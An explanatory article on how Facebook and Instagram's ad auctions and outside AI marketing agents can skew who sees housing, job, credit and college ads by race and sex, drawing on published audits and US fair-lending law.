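# How ad delivery algorithms and marketing agents can discriminate by race and sex without being told to

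## How does an ad reach one person and not another?

Ad delivery is the stage of online advertising when a platform such as Facebook or Instagram chooses who sees an ad from among the people the advertiser is willing to reach. Its software chooses by predicting who will respond and what it will cost to reach them. Audits have found that the audience can skew heavily towards one race or sex even when the advertiser asked to reach everyone. In the United States, this skew becomes a legal matter when the ad offers a home, a job or a loan.

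Since April 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has let other firms' AI agents create and run campaigns inside an advertiser's account. Researchers have measured skew on the platforms themselves, but there is little direct evidence about agents so far, and most conclusions about them are inferences from how the platforms work.

### Who may see the ad

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides online advertising into two phases, ad creation and ad delivery. A mortgage lender in Cleveland that wants more applications creates an ad by writing the text, picking an image and saying how much it is willing to pay. It also chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting. In ad delivery, the platform chooses which people in the targeted audience do see it.

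Most advertisers can choose people by age, location or interests, or upload a list of existing customers. They can also have the platform use such a list as a "seed" to find similar people, who form a lookalike audience. Mortgage advertisers have fewer options because Instagram limits the targeting categories available for credit, job and housing ads. In a March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers in these areas from targeting by age, gender or zip code. It also agreed to require their location targeting to cover at least a 15-mile radius around any address or city centre, according to *From Catalogs to Clicks*, a 2019 article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*.

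Suppose the lender targets everyone within 25 miles of downtown Cleveland and sets no other criteria. Everyone in that area is eligible to see the ad, but the lender's budget covers only some of them, and the lender has not said which. If women make up half of the eligible people and a third of those who see the ad, that gap is delivery skew, and the lender's targeting does not explain it.

### The auction

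A nurse who lives inside that circle opens Instagram and starts scrolling. As she nears a spot where an ad will appear, Meta's system gathers the ads that could go there, thins them out in several ranking stages and enters the remainder in an auction. That is the account of Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta's own engineers. The auction is for this one showing to this one person, and the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

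> total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid represents what a result, such as an application, is worth to the advertiser. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to click, apply or buy. The ad quality score is based on signs such as how often viewers hide the ad or whether its wording is sensational.

In an invented example, the bid comes to $40 per application, and Meta's models estimate the nurse's chance of applying at 1% and her neighbour's at 2%. Multiplying the bid by each chance gives 40 cents for the nurse and 80 cents for the neighbour. Adding 5 cents for quality brings the mortgage ad's total value to 45 cents for the nurse and 85 cents for the neighbour. If the best rival ad, for running shoes, has a total value of 60 cents for either of them, the neighbour sees the mortgage ad and the nurse sees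 the shoe ad, though nobody compared the two people or decided that the nurse should not hear about mortgages. The outcome depends on what other advertisers will pay as much as on any prediction about mortgages. If the shoe company had valued the neighbour at a dollar, the neighbour would have seen the shoe ad too.

Imana and colleagues say that in practice Meta's machine learning controls all three terms in the formula, including the bid, which the advertiser appears to control, and that the advertiser sees none of them. Meta controls the bid through automatic bidding. Under the simplest option in *Bid Strategy*, a Meta guide for developers, the lender sets a budget and Meta bids on its behalf, raising the bid as needed to get results. A lender that wants more control can set a target cost per result, which Meta tries to meet but doesn't guarantee, or a bid cap. Even with a cap, Meta chooses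 the bid for each person within that limit.

Meta alone calculates the estimated action rate. According to Instagram, its models may use a person's activity on and off Meta's services, and the estimates improve as more people see an ad and respond to it. Early responses to the lender's ad therefore help determine who sees it later.

The published formula also leaves out part of the procedure. Ali and colleagues note that platforms hold back ads from an advertiser that has just reached the same user, and spread an advertiser's money over the life of the campaign. They add that the platforms document these adjustments poorly.

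### Goals and budgets

A setting called the optimization goal determines what counts as an "action". For a campaign meant to gather leads (the contact details of possible customers), the choices in Meta's *Bidding overview* include leads, "quality" leads and link clicks. Other campaigns can aim at purchases, or simply at showing the ad. Meta uses the goal to decide who gets the ad, so a person who clicks on mortgage ads out of curiosity is a good prospect when the goal is link clicks but a poor one when the goal is leads.

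In an example from Meta, an advertiser promoting an app can set up a campaign to spend about $10 per thousand daily unique views or $10 per installation. Both versions have app installs as their stated objective, and in both the advertiser pays by the impression. They differ only in their optimization goal, which changes the people Meta looks for.

An impression is one showing of an ad, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. Ten thousand impressions could mean that ten thousand people each saw the lender's ad once, or that two thousand people each saw it five times. A soft drink seller may find the repetition worth paying for. But for a person who might have applied for a loan, seeing the ad once instead of never matters far more than seeing it a fifth time. A fairness measure that counts impressions can therefore produce different results from one that counts people.

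The budget can be daily or cover the whole campaign. A campaign can have several "ad sets", each with its own audience. Our lender might have one for first-time buyers and one for people refinancing. It can fund each separately, or it can give the campaign a single budget and let Meta divide the money between them, as Meta's *Bidding* describes. With a single budget, Meta decides how much to spend on finding first-time buyers.

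### What "emergent" means

The audience can be skewed by race or sex even though neither the formula nor the lender's targeting includes them. If the models give men higher estimated action rates than women on average, or if other advertisers bid more for women, more of the lender's impressions will go to men. Such a skew is emergent, meaning that it follows from the objective and the data without anyone having specified it. Imana and colleagues likewise write that bias at the delivery stage "can emerge" under neutral targeting.

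An emergent pattern may be predictable to someone who knows the data, and a company may know about it for years. Skew can emerge without a data field for sex, since browsing habits and location can carry much of the same information, but it can also emerge when the system has one. When the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019, it alleged that the company's delivery system used data that included users' sex and close stand-ins for other protected traits.

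### Where a marketing agent sits

A marketing agent is an AI system that pursues a marketing goal by itself, choosing audiences, messages, offers and budgets over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a slogan on request, it acts, checks the result and acts again.

Meta opened its ad accounts to outside agents on April 29, 2026, when it connected its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT, according to the trade site PPC Land in *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero*. The connection is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* explains that agents can use it to create and edit ads and campaigns, run experiments and read the account's history. In July Meta opened the server to any developer. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*,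 add that agents can build and delete custom audiences and get results broken down by age and gender. They quote early users including Triple Whale, a software company whose chief executive calls its agent Moby an "autonomous AI operator for ecommerce brands".

The agent takes over the advertiser's role, but its ads still go through the platform's auction. Meta says the auction works the same way for ads that arrive through software as for ads that people make in Meta's own tools.

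| Decision | Without an agent | With a marketing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the ad | Lender's staff | Agent, within the lender's limits |
| Text and images | Lender's staff | Agent, within the lender's limits |
| Optimization goal, budget, any bid cap | Lender's staff | Agent, within the lender's limits |
| Bid for each person | Meta | Meta |
| Estimated action rate and ad quality score | Meta | Meta |

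The agent is an optimizer working on top of Meta's own. Suppose the lender tells an agent to bring in applications as cheaply as possible. The agent writes four versions of the ad, runs them for three days, finds that one yields applications at half the cost of the rest, and moves the money there. All its cost figures came from Meta's auctions, so if those auctions favoured one group, the figures already reflect it. Meanwhile, Meta's models learn from people's responses to the ads the agent chose to run. The two systems could therefore reinforce the same bias without any instruction about race or sex, but the diagram doesn't show whether they do in practice, which has to be tested with evidence.

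The lender can limit what the agent does. Under the rules Levitan and Patel describe, an account owner can let an agent see performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or ads, or can require approval before it acts. Their examples all concern the kinds of action the agent may take, so a lender could apply every one of them and still know nothing about the make-up of the audience that sees its ads.

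### The legal vocabulary

The two federal laws that matter most for the lender are the Fair Housing Act (FHA), which covers housing and home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit. A mortgage falls under both. Each law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, and the groups defined by those traits are called protected classes. The FHA's traits, as HUD (2026) lists them, are race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. ECOA shares several of these and adds others, including age, marital status and income from public assistance. A lender that turned away a 70-year-old because of her age would risk violating ECOA whether or not the loan was for a house.

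A proxy is a permitted data field that carries information about a protected trait. Postal code is the usual example because, in a segregated city, a lender can often use it to make a good guess at an applicant's race.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. It does not require malice. In 2016, ProPublica reporters showed how easily it could happen on Facebook by placing housing ads that explicitly excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Steering is directing people towards different homes, loans or terms according to a protected trait. Consumer Compliance Outlook cites a bank that used predictive analytics to decide instantly whether to show a stranger visiting its website a credit card for people with average credit or a better one. The article warns that such software could push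 a customer who qualifies for a prime product towards a subprime one, which would be steering if the choice were based on race or sex.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected class from a neutral policy, and a claim does not require proof of intent. A lender that refuses all mortgages under $100,000 applies one rule to everybody, but it will turn away more Black applicants where Black families tend to buy cheaper homes. The lender would then have to show that the rule serves a business need that no less harmful rule could meet. Disparate impact fits emergent skew better than the other legal concepts do, but its legal standing is the least secure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule implementing ECOA, declared in April 2026 that the statute does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The Supreme Court accepted such claims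 under the FHA in 2015. HUD has proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations and leaving interpretation to the courts, and the plan was still a proposal after a supplemental notice in August (HUD, 2026).

### Why an unseen ad matters

The nurse loses little by missing an ad for running shoes, but missing the mortgage ad may keep her from getting a loan, because she cannot apply for an offer she never heard of. An applicant whom a bank refuses knows about the refusal and can ask why or complain. The nurse saw an ad for shoes, and nothing on her screen showed that a mortgage ad had lost to it by 15 cents.

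One lost auction matters little, and a borrower can learn about mortgages in other ways. But if several lenders optimize for the same goal on the same platform, the prediction that kept one lender's ad from her will probably keep the others' ads from her too. Comparing the loan offers in her feed won't reveal the ones she was never shown. Consumer Compliance Outlook contrasts this with the Sears mail-order catalog, which showed every customer the same pages and let Black customers under Jim Crow buy the same goods as white customers, at lower prices than in rural stores.

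In its 2019 settlement, Facebook promised to build a tool that would let any user look up any housing or credit ad running anywhere in the country. The tool helps only people who already suspect they aren't being shown some ads and look for them.

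## What have audits found when advertisers targeted everyone equally?

Borrowers cannot see the ads they missed, and researchers can hardly do better, because platforms publish neither their delivery models nor the scores those models give to people. Most auditors have therefore opened an advertiser's account, bought ads aimed at a balanced audience and read the reports that any advertiser gets. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) calls this "black-box" auditing, meaning that the auditor has only the features the platform offers to every advertiser.

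Most of these audits concern Facebook, which tells advertisers the age and sex of the people who saw an ad. Two earlier studies looked at Google and counted ads that other people had bought.

### Arrest records and executive jobs

When Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University searched Google for her own name, an ad from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, falsely suggested that she had an arrest record. To check for a pattern, she searched for 2,184 full names of real people on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads (Sweeney 2013, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*). She chose first names that parents gave mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, or mostly to white babies, such as Jill and Emma.

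On google.com, Instant Checkmate ads appeared 366 times for the Black-identifying names, and 92% of them suggested a criminal record. They appeared 66 times for the white-identifying names, and 80% suggested a record. On Reuters, the word "arrest" was in more than 80% of the company's ads for DeShawn and Jermaine and about a quarter of those for Jill and Emma. One exception was Dustin, a mostly white name, which drew "arrest" ads 81% of the time. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

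Sweeney's finding was not delivery skew, because it concerned the race of the person searched for, not the person who saw the ad. She also could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate said it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the difference came from how Google chose among those texts, which an outsider could not observe.

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used 1,000 simulated browsers to study who receives an ad. They set the gender on Google's ad-settings page to male for half the browsers and female for the rest. Every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the ads on the *Times of India* site. Google showed ads for a career-coaching service, which promised jobs paying "$200k+", 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female browsers.

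That test ran in May 2014. When the researchers repeated it in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, too few for a firm conclusion, though always to male browsers. Of their five experiments on gender, only the one in May gave a statistically significant result. They also could not tell who caused the gap. The coaching company might have asked Google to show the ads to men, in which case the gap came from targeting and not from delivery. Only the advertiser and Google could know, so the next group of researchers ran their own ads.

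### Inferring race from a map

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They could easily measure skew by sex because Facebook reports the sex of the people who saw an ad. Facebook does not report their race, but it does report which television market they were in, such as the Charlotte or Raleigh-Durham area. North Carolina publishes a list of its registered voters with their names, addresses and self-reported race.

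The researchers gave Facebook a target list of 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington markets and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets. If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the ad, that person was almost certainly a Black voter, because the list contained no white voters from Charlotte. A second list swapped the markets, with Black voters from Raleigh-Durham and white voters from Charlotte, so that the researchers would not mistake a difference between cities for a difference between races.

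The inference of race is good but not perfect. The researchers could not classify about 10% of the ads' viewers, who were outside the chosen markets, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling. The method also covers only registered voters who call themselves Black or white. At Facebook's request, the researchers relabelled the fraction of white users on their charts as "estimated".

### Budgets, words and pictures

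The researchers first ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were over 55% men, while the most expensive reached audiences that were under 45% men. An advertiser can therefore change the ratio of men to women in its audience by changing only the budget. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested such an effect after a test of science-career ads. In all later tests, the researchers gave competing versions the same budget.

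The researchers next compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. At first both ads had a blank white image and no headline or text, and differed only in the website they linked to. The audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text changed little. After the researchers added a picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience was on average more than 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

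Facebook might produce this skew by showing both ads to everybody at first and adjusting once men click on one and women on the other, or by predicting the response from the picture before anyone has responded. The skew was there from the start of each run, which suggests prediction. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had swapped, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

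One test used pictures that people could not see. An image file can store how transparent each pixel is, as well as its colour. The researchers took five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. They checked that a copy looked like a white square in a Facebook feed, although the file still held all the data of the original. They ran ads with these copies, the visible originals and five truly blank images, using the same headline, text and link throughout.

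When the researchers targeted adults across the United States, the "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 58% men, and the "female" pictures reached audiences that were about 44% men. When they targeted a smaller audience, the shares of men were 43% and 39%. In both cases, the invisible pictures produced the same split as the visible ones.

Since the invisible pictures all looked the same to people, viewers could not have responded to them differently. Facebook's software must have analyzed the image files and steered the ads based on their contents. This does not show whether the software recognized "things men like" or only shapes and colours that went with past clicks. The software presumably learned those associations from how people had responded to earlier ads, but the delivery of an advertiser's new ad can be skewed before anyone responds to it.

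### Lumber, taxis and apartments

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job to see whether the same thing happened where it might break the law. Each job had five versions of the ad, one with no people in the picture and the others showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours, targeted the same people and used the same bidding strategy, with clicks as the goal.

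The lumber job ads with the most skewed delivery reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The five janitor ads together reached an audience that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

The racial figures for jobs have a weakness that the figures for sex do not, because the job ads went to only one audience, in which all the white voters lived in one group of markets and all the Black voters in the other. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, the result would look like a racial difference. The researchers controlled for this in housing by running every ad twice, swapping the two groups of markets the second time.

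The audiences for the housing ads, which offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy, differed little by sex but a good deal by race. The audience was 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale, which fits no obvious stereotype about wealth. A generic ad linking to Google's home page, run at the same time for comparison, reached about as small a share of white people as the luxury rentals did, although the target list was half white. This may only mean that Black voters on the list were more likely than white voters to have Facebook accounts or to be online that day. The evidence of skew is therefore the 22-point gap between two housing ads that ran side by side, not either ad's distance from an even split.

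The delivery figures don't show how many people lost a chance at a job or a home by missing an ad. A woman who missed a lumber ad, for example, lost nothing if she would never have taken the job. The ads led to general listings on other companies' websites, and the researchers did not track who applied or who got a job or a home. They also warn that their lumber ads may not be typical of lumber ads.

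Even so, the results mattered because Facebook had answered HUD's 2019 charge by saying that the agency had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a part in discrimination. This audit later served as a starting point for a Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*.

### The paired-ad method

The design behind these tests is the paired-ad audit, which Imana and colleagues credit Ali and colleagues with developing. In its current form it goes like this:

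1. Choose two ads that differ only in the thing to be tested, such as the picture or the employer.
2. Build an audience with known numbers from each group. If the platform does not report the trait, arrange the audience so that location reveals it.
3. Run both ads at the same time, to the same audience, with the same budget and goal.
4. For each ad, work out what share of its viewers belonged to the group in question.
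5. Test whether the gap between the two shares is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat with fresh audiences and, where location stands in for the trait, with the locations swapped.

For the fifth step, the auditors use a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

> Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the group's shares of the two audiences, s is its share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. If the platform treated the two ads alike, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. Suppose each ad reaches 1,000 people, and women make up 52% of one audience and 44% of the other. Z is then 3.6, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With only 100 people in each audience, the same percentages give a Z of 1.1, which is too small to rule out chance.

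A single ad with a lopsided audience has many possible explanations. Running a pair removes most of them, because they affect both ads alike.

| Rival explanation | What the design does about it |
|---|---|
| Targeting: the advertiser chose a lopsided audience | The auditor builds one audience and uses it for both ads |
| Timing: more men than women were online that day | Both ads run at the same time |
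| Competition: other advertisers bid more for women | Both ads face the same rivals with the same budget |
| Location: people in one city like the ad better | The auditor repeats the test with the locations swapped |
| Qualifications: more men than women have the skills | Both ads offer jobs that require the same skills |

However, this design detects only differences between two ads. If a platform showed every job ad to four men for each woman, two paired job ads would have matching audiences, and the platform would pass the audit.

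### Similar jobs, different workforces

The 2019 tests did not control for qualifications. Lumber companies and supermarkets want different skills, so Facebook could have argued that it was only finding qualified people, which US employment law may allow. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for this by pairing real vacancies that called for similar qualifications at employers whose existing workforces had different proportions of men and women.

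One pair of ads was for driving jobs at Domino's, the pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. According to the figures used in the audit, 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. A second pair was for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and at Netflix, which had a larger share of women in technical jobs. The third was for sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. Nationally, women made up about 18% of sales staff in car dealerships and 62% in jewellery shops. The ads had neutral images, such as a company logo, and the goal was conversions, meaning actions such as applying.

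The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a statistically significant skew that matched the sex makeup of the existing workforce. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women. A person qualified for one driving job was qualified for the other, so differences in skill cannot explain the result.

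On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew. The ninth, for the sales jobs, was just over the threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it skewed toward men or women. These results favor LinkedIn, but the available data make them less conclusive. LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the sex of viewers, so the researchers inferred it from counties, as the 2019 audit had inferred race from television markets. LinkedIn also hides counties where only one or two people saw an ad, which removed 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs with a published breakdown.

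The samples that remained were small. In one run, women received 54% of the usable impressions for Instacart and 49% of those for Domino's. With about 900 impressions across the two ads, this gap could easily be chance. The LinkedIn tests are therefore better at ruling out a large skew than a small one. For the sales jobs on Facebook, the gap had a Z-score of 11 or more, which chance would almost never produce.

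The researchers then changed the goal of their Facebook ads from conversions to reach, which asks the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gap narrowed for all three pairs of jobs but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each. The advertiser's goal therefore seems to cause only part of the skew. Imana and colleagues argue that Facebook cannot blame the advertiser for the skew that remains under the more neutral goal.

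The audit controlled for skill but could not rule out a difference in interest, because the researchers never saw the platform's predictions. Women on Facebook may respond more often than men to an Instacart ad, and the platform may have predicted this correctly. The researchers argue that the resulting skew in delivery could still count as unlawful discrimination, even if it serves the platform's business, because interest in a particular grocery company is not a qualification for driving.

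### The face in the ad

The 2019 audit varied the people pictured in its job ads but reached no clear answer about their effect. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) ran the same Facebook ad for a career guide with 100 different stock photographs, changing only the person pictured. The photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, of Black and white people, and of people in five age groups from children to the elderly. To infer viewers' race, they used voters from Florida and North Carolina. Fewer than 1% of impressions fell outside those states, which made the inference more accurate than it had been with neighbouring television markets.

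Ads that pictured a Black person reached an audience that was 74% Black, compared with 56% for ads that pictured a white person. Facebook also tended to show older faces to older people, and it showed pictures of children more to women. It did not match viewers to pictures by sex in the same way, since pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men, and men over 55 received far more ads with young women than with young men.

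The clothes, lighting or background in the photographs, rather than the people in them, might have caused the skew. To test this, the researchers used an image generator called StyleGAN 2 to invent five people and produce 20 versions of each, changing race, sex and age while keeping almost everything else the same. After adjusting for age and sex, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points. The effect had been 25 points in a comparable run with stock photographs, so the clothes and lighting had not caused the skew. Sex was harder to isolate, because making a male face female also tended to broaden its smile.

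Finally, they placed the invented faces in ads for the same eleven kinds of job as in the 2019 audit. The audience for a lumber job was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Across all the jobs, picturing a Black woman instead of a white woman raised the Black share of the audience by 14 percentage points, and the effect for men was smaller but still significant. The sex of the person pictured did not significantly change how many women saw a job ad.

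Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which job ads picturing more diverse people attracted more minority applicants without putting off others. But those experiments concern people who see the ad. Facebook may show an ad picturing a Black employee to fewer white people, and one picturing a white employee to fewer Black people, even if the employer didn't mean to exclude anyone. The employer wouldn't learn this from Facebook's reports, which leave out race.

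### Ads for colleges

In the audits so far, the concern was that people would miss out on opportunities. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studied ads that could harm the people who saw them. For-profit colleges in the United States have a history of recruiting heavily among racial minorities. Research cited in the paper finds that their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

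The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and most admitted the great majority of applicants, so distance and grades should have mattered little. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. The researchers ran ads for the colleges on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024, each for one day on a $50 budget. The first ads showed only a campus or a logo and invited people to enrol in an online degree.

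In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad had the larger share of Black viewers, and in five of them the difference was statistically significant. The skew grew when the researchers switched to pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which showed mostly Black people for the for-profit colleges and mostly white people for the public ones. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap rose from 7 percentage points to 11. The advertiser's choice of picture added to the skew from Meta's own associations.

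Another test used three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the Colorado State ad that ran alongside it. In the other two pairs, the private university's ad also reached an audience with a larger share of Black people, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. If a college reformed its marketing and targeted everyone equally, its ads could still go disproportionately to the people it used to pursue.

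Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out another explanation. Black users may be more likely to respond because they are more familiar with Strayer's name or know someone who went there. As with the driving jobs, the audit shows that Meta delivered two similar offers differently by race, but it does not show that Meta's predictions were wrong.

The study also gives a good reason to distrust the raw percentages. In additional tests, the researchers inferred race from states instead of television markets. One for-profit ad's audience was about 52% Black in one run and 70% when they swapped the states. Whatever caused that difference, it was as large as many of the skews in these studies, so the figure for one ad means little without the figure for the ad it was paired with.

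### Since 2023, and beyond Facebook

All the job and housing ads described above ran before 2023. That year Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System, first for housing ads and then for job and credit ads. The system adjusts bids to bring delivery closer to a demographic baseline. It did not cover education ads, so the college audit does not measure how well it works. Imana and colleagues examined that question in 2025. Because the 90% male audience for lumber jobs is evidence of how Facebook delivered ads in 2019 or earlier, it should not be taken as an estimate of how such an ad would be delivered in 2026.

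None of these studies advertised a mortgage or a credit card. It is reasonable to infer from the results for job, housing and college ads that Meta's system would also skew a lender's ad, but the size and even the direction of the skew could differ. The test campaigns were also small and short, usually lasting a day or less. A lender's campaign may run for months while the platform learns from thousands of responses, which could strengthen the initial skew or correct it.

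Outside the United States, the best-known tests are those of Global Witness, a non-profit that placed job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Facebook showed its ads for mechanics mostly to men and its ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KVIA. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that women made up 79% of the audience for the preschool ads. Mechanics and teachers need different training, so differences in qualifications remain a possible explanation, and these tests resemble the 2019 audit more than the 2021 one. According to Global Witness, Facebook replied to the group's British complaint by saying that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in".

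On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, Dotto (2025) reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, and found that the company had failed to show that the algorithm does not discriminate. Meta, which holds the data, therefore had the burden of explaining the results, whereas the outside auditors had had to rule out other explanations themselves.

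Researchers have run fewer of these audits on other platforms. The research group AlgorithmWatch repeated the 2019 tests with European users in 2020 and also looked at Google's delivery of job ads. Two recent audits of TikTok concern other traits. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) looks at the price of the user's phone and the user's behaviour, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) looks at advertising to minors. More than half of the 1,346 ads recorded in the second audit were undisclosed. An auditor who buys ads and reads the platform's delivery reports would presumably miss those.

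Audits have focused on Facebook partly for practical reasons. Kaplan and colleagues say they studied only Facebook because they lacked the necessary targeting and reporting tools on other platforms. Cost is also a constraint, though a smaller one than one might expect. The 2021 audit of Facebook and LinkedIn required nearly $5,000 in ads and several months of work.

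## Why does optimizing for clicks or cost produce skew?

The auditors could measure skew but could not see the predictions or rival bids behind it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) names three main causes: the platform's prediction of who will find an ad relevant, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. In practice, skew also arises because a small budget makes the effect of competition worse and because a platform learns more slowly about small groups than about large ones.

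### Predictions and prices

Suppose a lender will pay $5 for each click on its ad, and two groups of equal size use the platform equally often. The platform predicts that 2.4% of the first group and 2.0% of the second will click. Leaving aside the ad quality score, one impression is worth 12 cents in the first group ($5 × 2.4%) and 10 cents in the second.

The ad wins an auction if the best rival ad has a lower value. Suppose that rival value changes from one auction to the next and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 16 cents. Then:

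> chance of winning = (value of the impression − 4) ÷ (16 − 4)

The ad wins 8/12, or 67%, of the auctions for the first group and 6/12, or 50%, of those for the second. With 1,000 auctions for each group, it wins 667 and 500, so 57% of its impressions go to the first group and 43% to the second.

The skew is larger than the difference in predictions that caused it. The first group's predicted click rate is 20% higher, but the group gets 33% more impressions. A bid has to exceed 4 cents to win anything, so impressions are proportional to the amount above 4 cents, which is 8 cents for the first group and 6 for the second.

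The 2.0% may also be a poor guess, because the platform has to predict responses to a new ad from responses to earlier ads, as with the invisible pictures that Ali and colleagues used. If people in the second group would actually click 2.4% of the time, they receive a quarter fewer impressions than they would have with an accurate estimate.

Now suppose that the platform correctly predicts 2.4% for both groups, so an impression in either group is worth 12 cents. Other advertisers want the second group more, so the rival value for that group runs from 6 to 18 cents. The ad again wins 67% of auctions for the first group and 50% for the second. Delivery is 57 to 43, as before, even though the prediction and the lender's bid are the same for both groups.

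### The science-career ads

The best-known evidence that prices have this effect comes from Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?* They ran a Facebook ad for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad, which read "Information about STEM careers", targeted all men and women over 18 in 191 countries. The site offered up to 20 cents a click, regardless of who clicked. In 29 countries, mostly rich ones, the ad reached too few people at that price, so the site raised its limit to as much as 60 cents.

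Men saw the ad 2.53 million times and women saw it 1.98 million times.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
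| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

These figures understate the gap in reach. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it, so the impressions for women came from fewer people.

Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations for why the ad reached fewer women than men. Women clicked at a higher rate than men at every age, so a lack of clicks did not explain the gap. Women also made up 54% of Facebook's users in the United States and were more active than men, so they were not hard to find. To test whether the platform had learned local prejudice about women's work, the researchers compared countries using World Bank data on women's employment, schooling and legal equality. The gap did not vary significantly with any of these measures.

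Price could explain the skew even though the site paid an average of 12.086 cents for a man's click and 12.087 cents for a woman's, because those averages cover only the auctions the ad won. If showing ads to women cost more and the site's limit was the same for everyone, the ad would have lost more auctions for women, and those losses would not appear in the averages.

The researchers collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each age group and sex in each country. The suggested bid averaged 45 cents and was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Suggested bids were especially high for women aged 25 to 44, and at those ages women's impressions fell furthest below men's.

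Data from a separate online retailer suggest why advertisers pay more to show ads to women. The retailer, which sold items such as picture frames and coat racks, ran identical ads to men and women in separate campaigns. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping carts. A woman's click is therefore worth more to such a shop, so it can afford to outbid a careers website to show her an ad.

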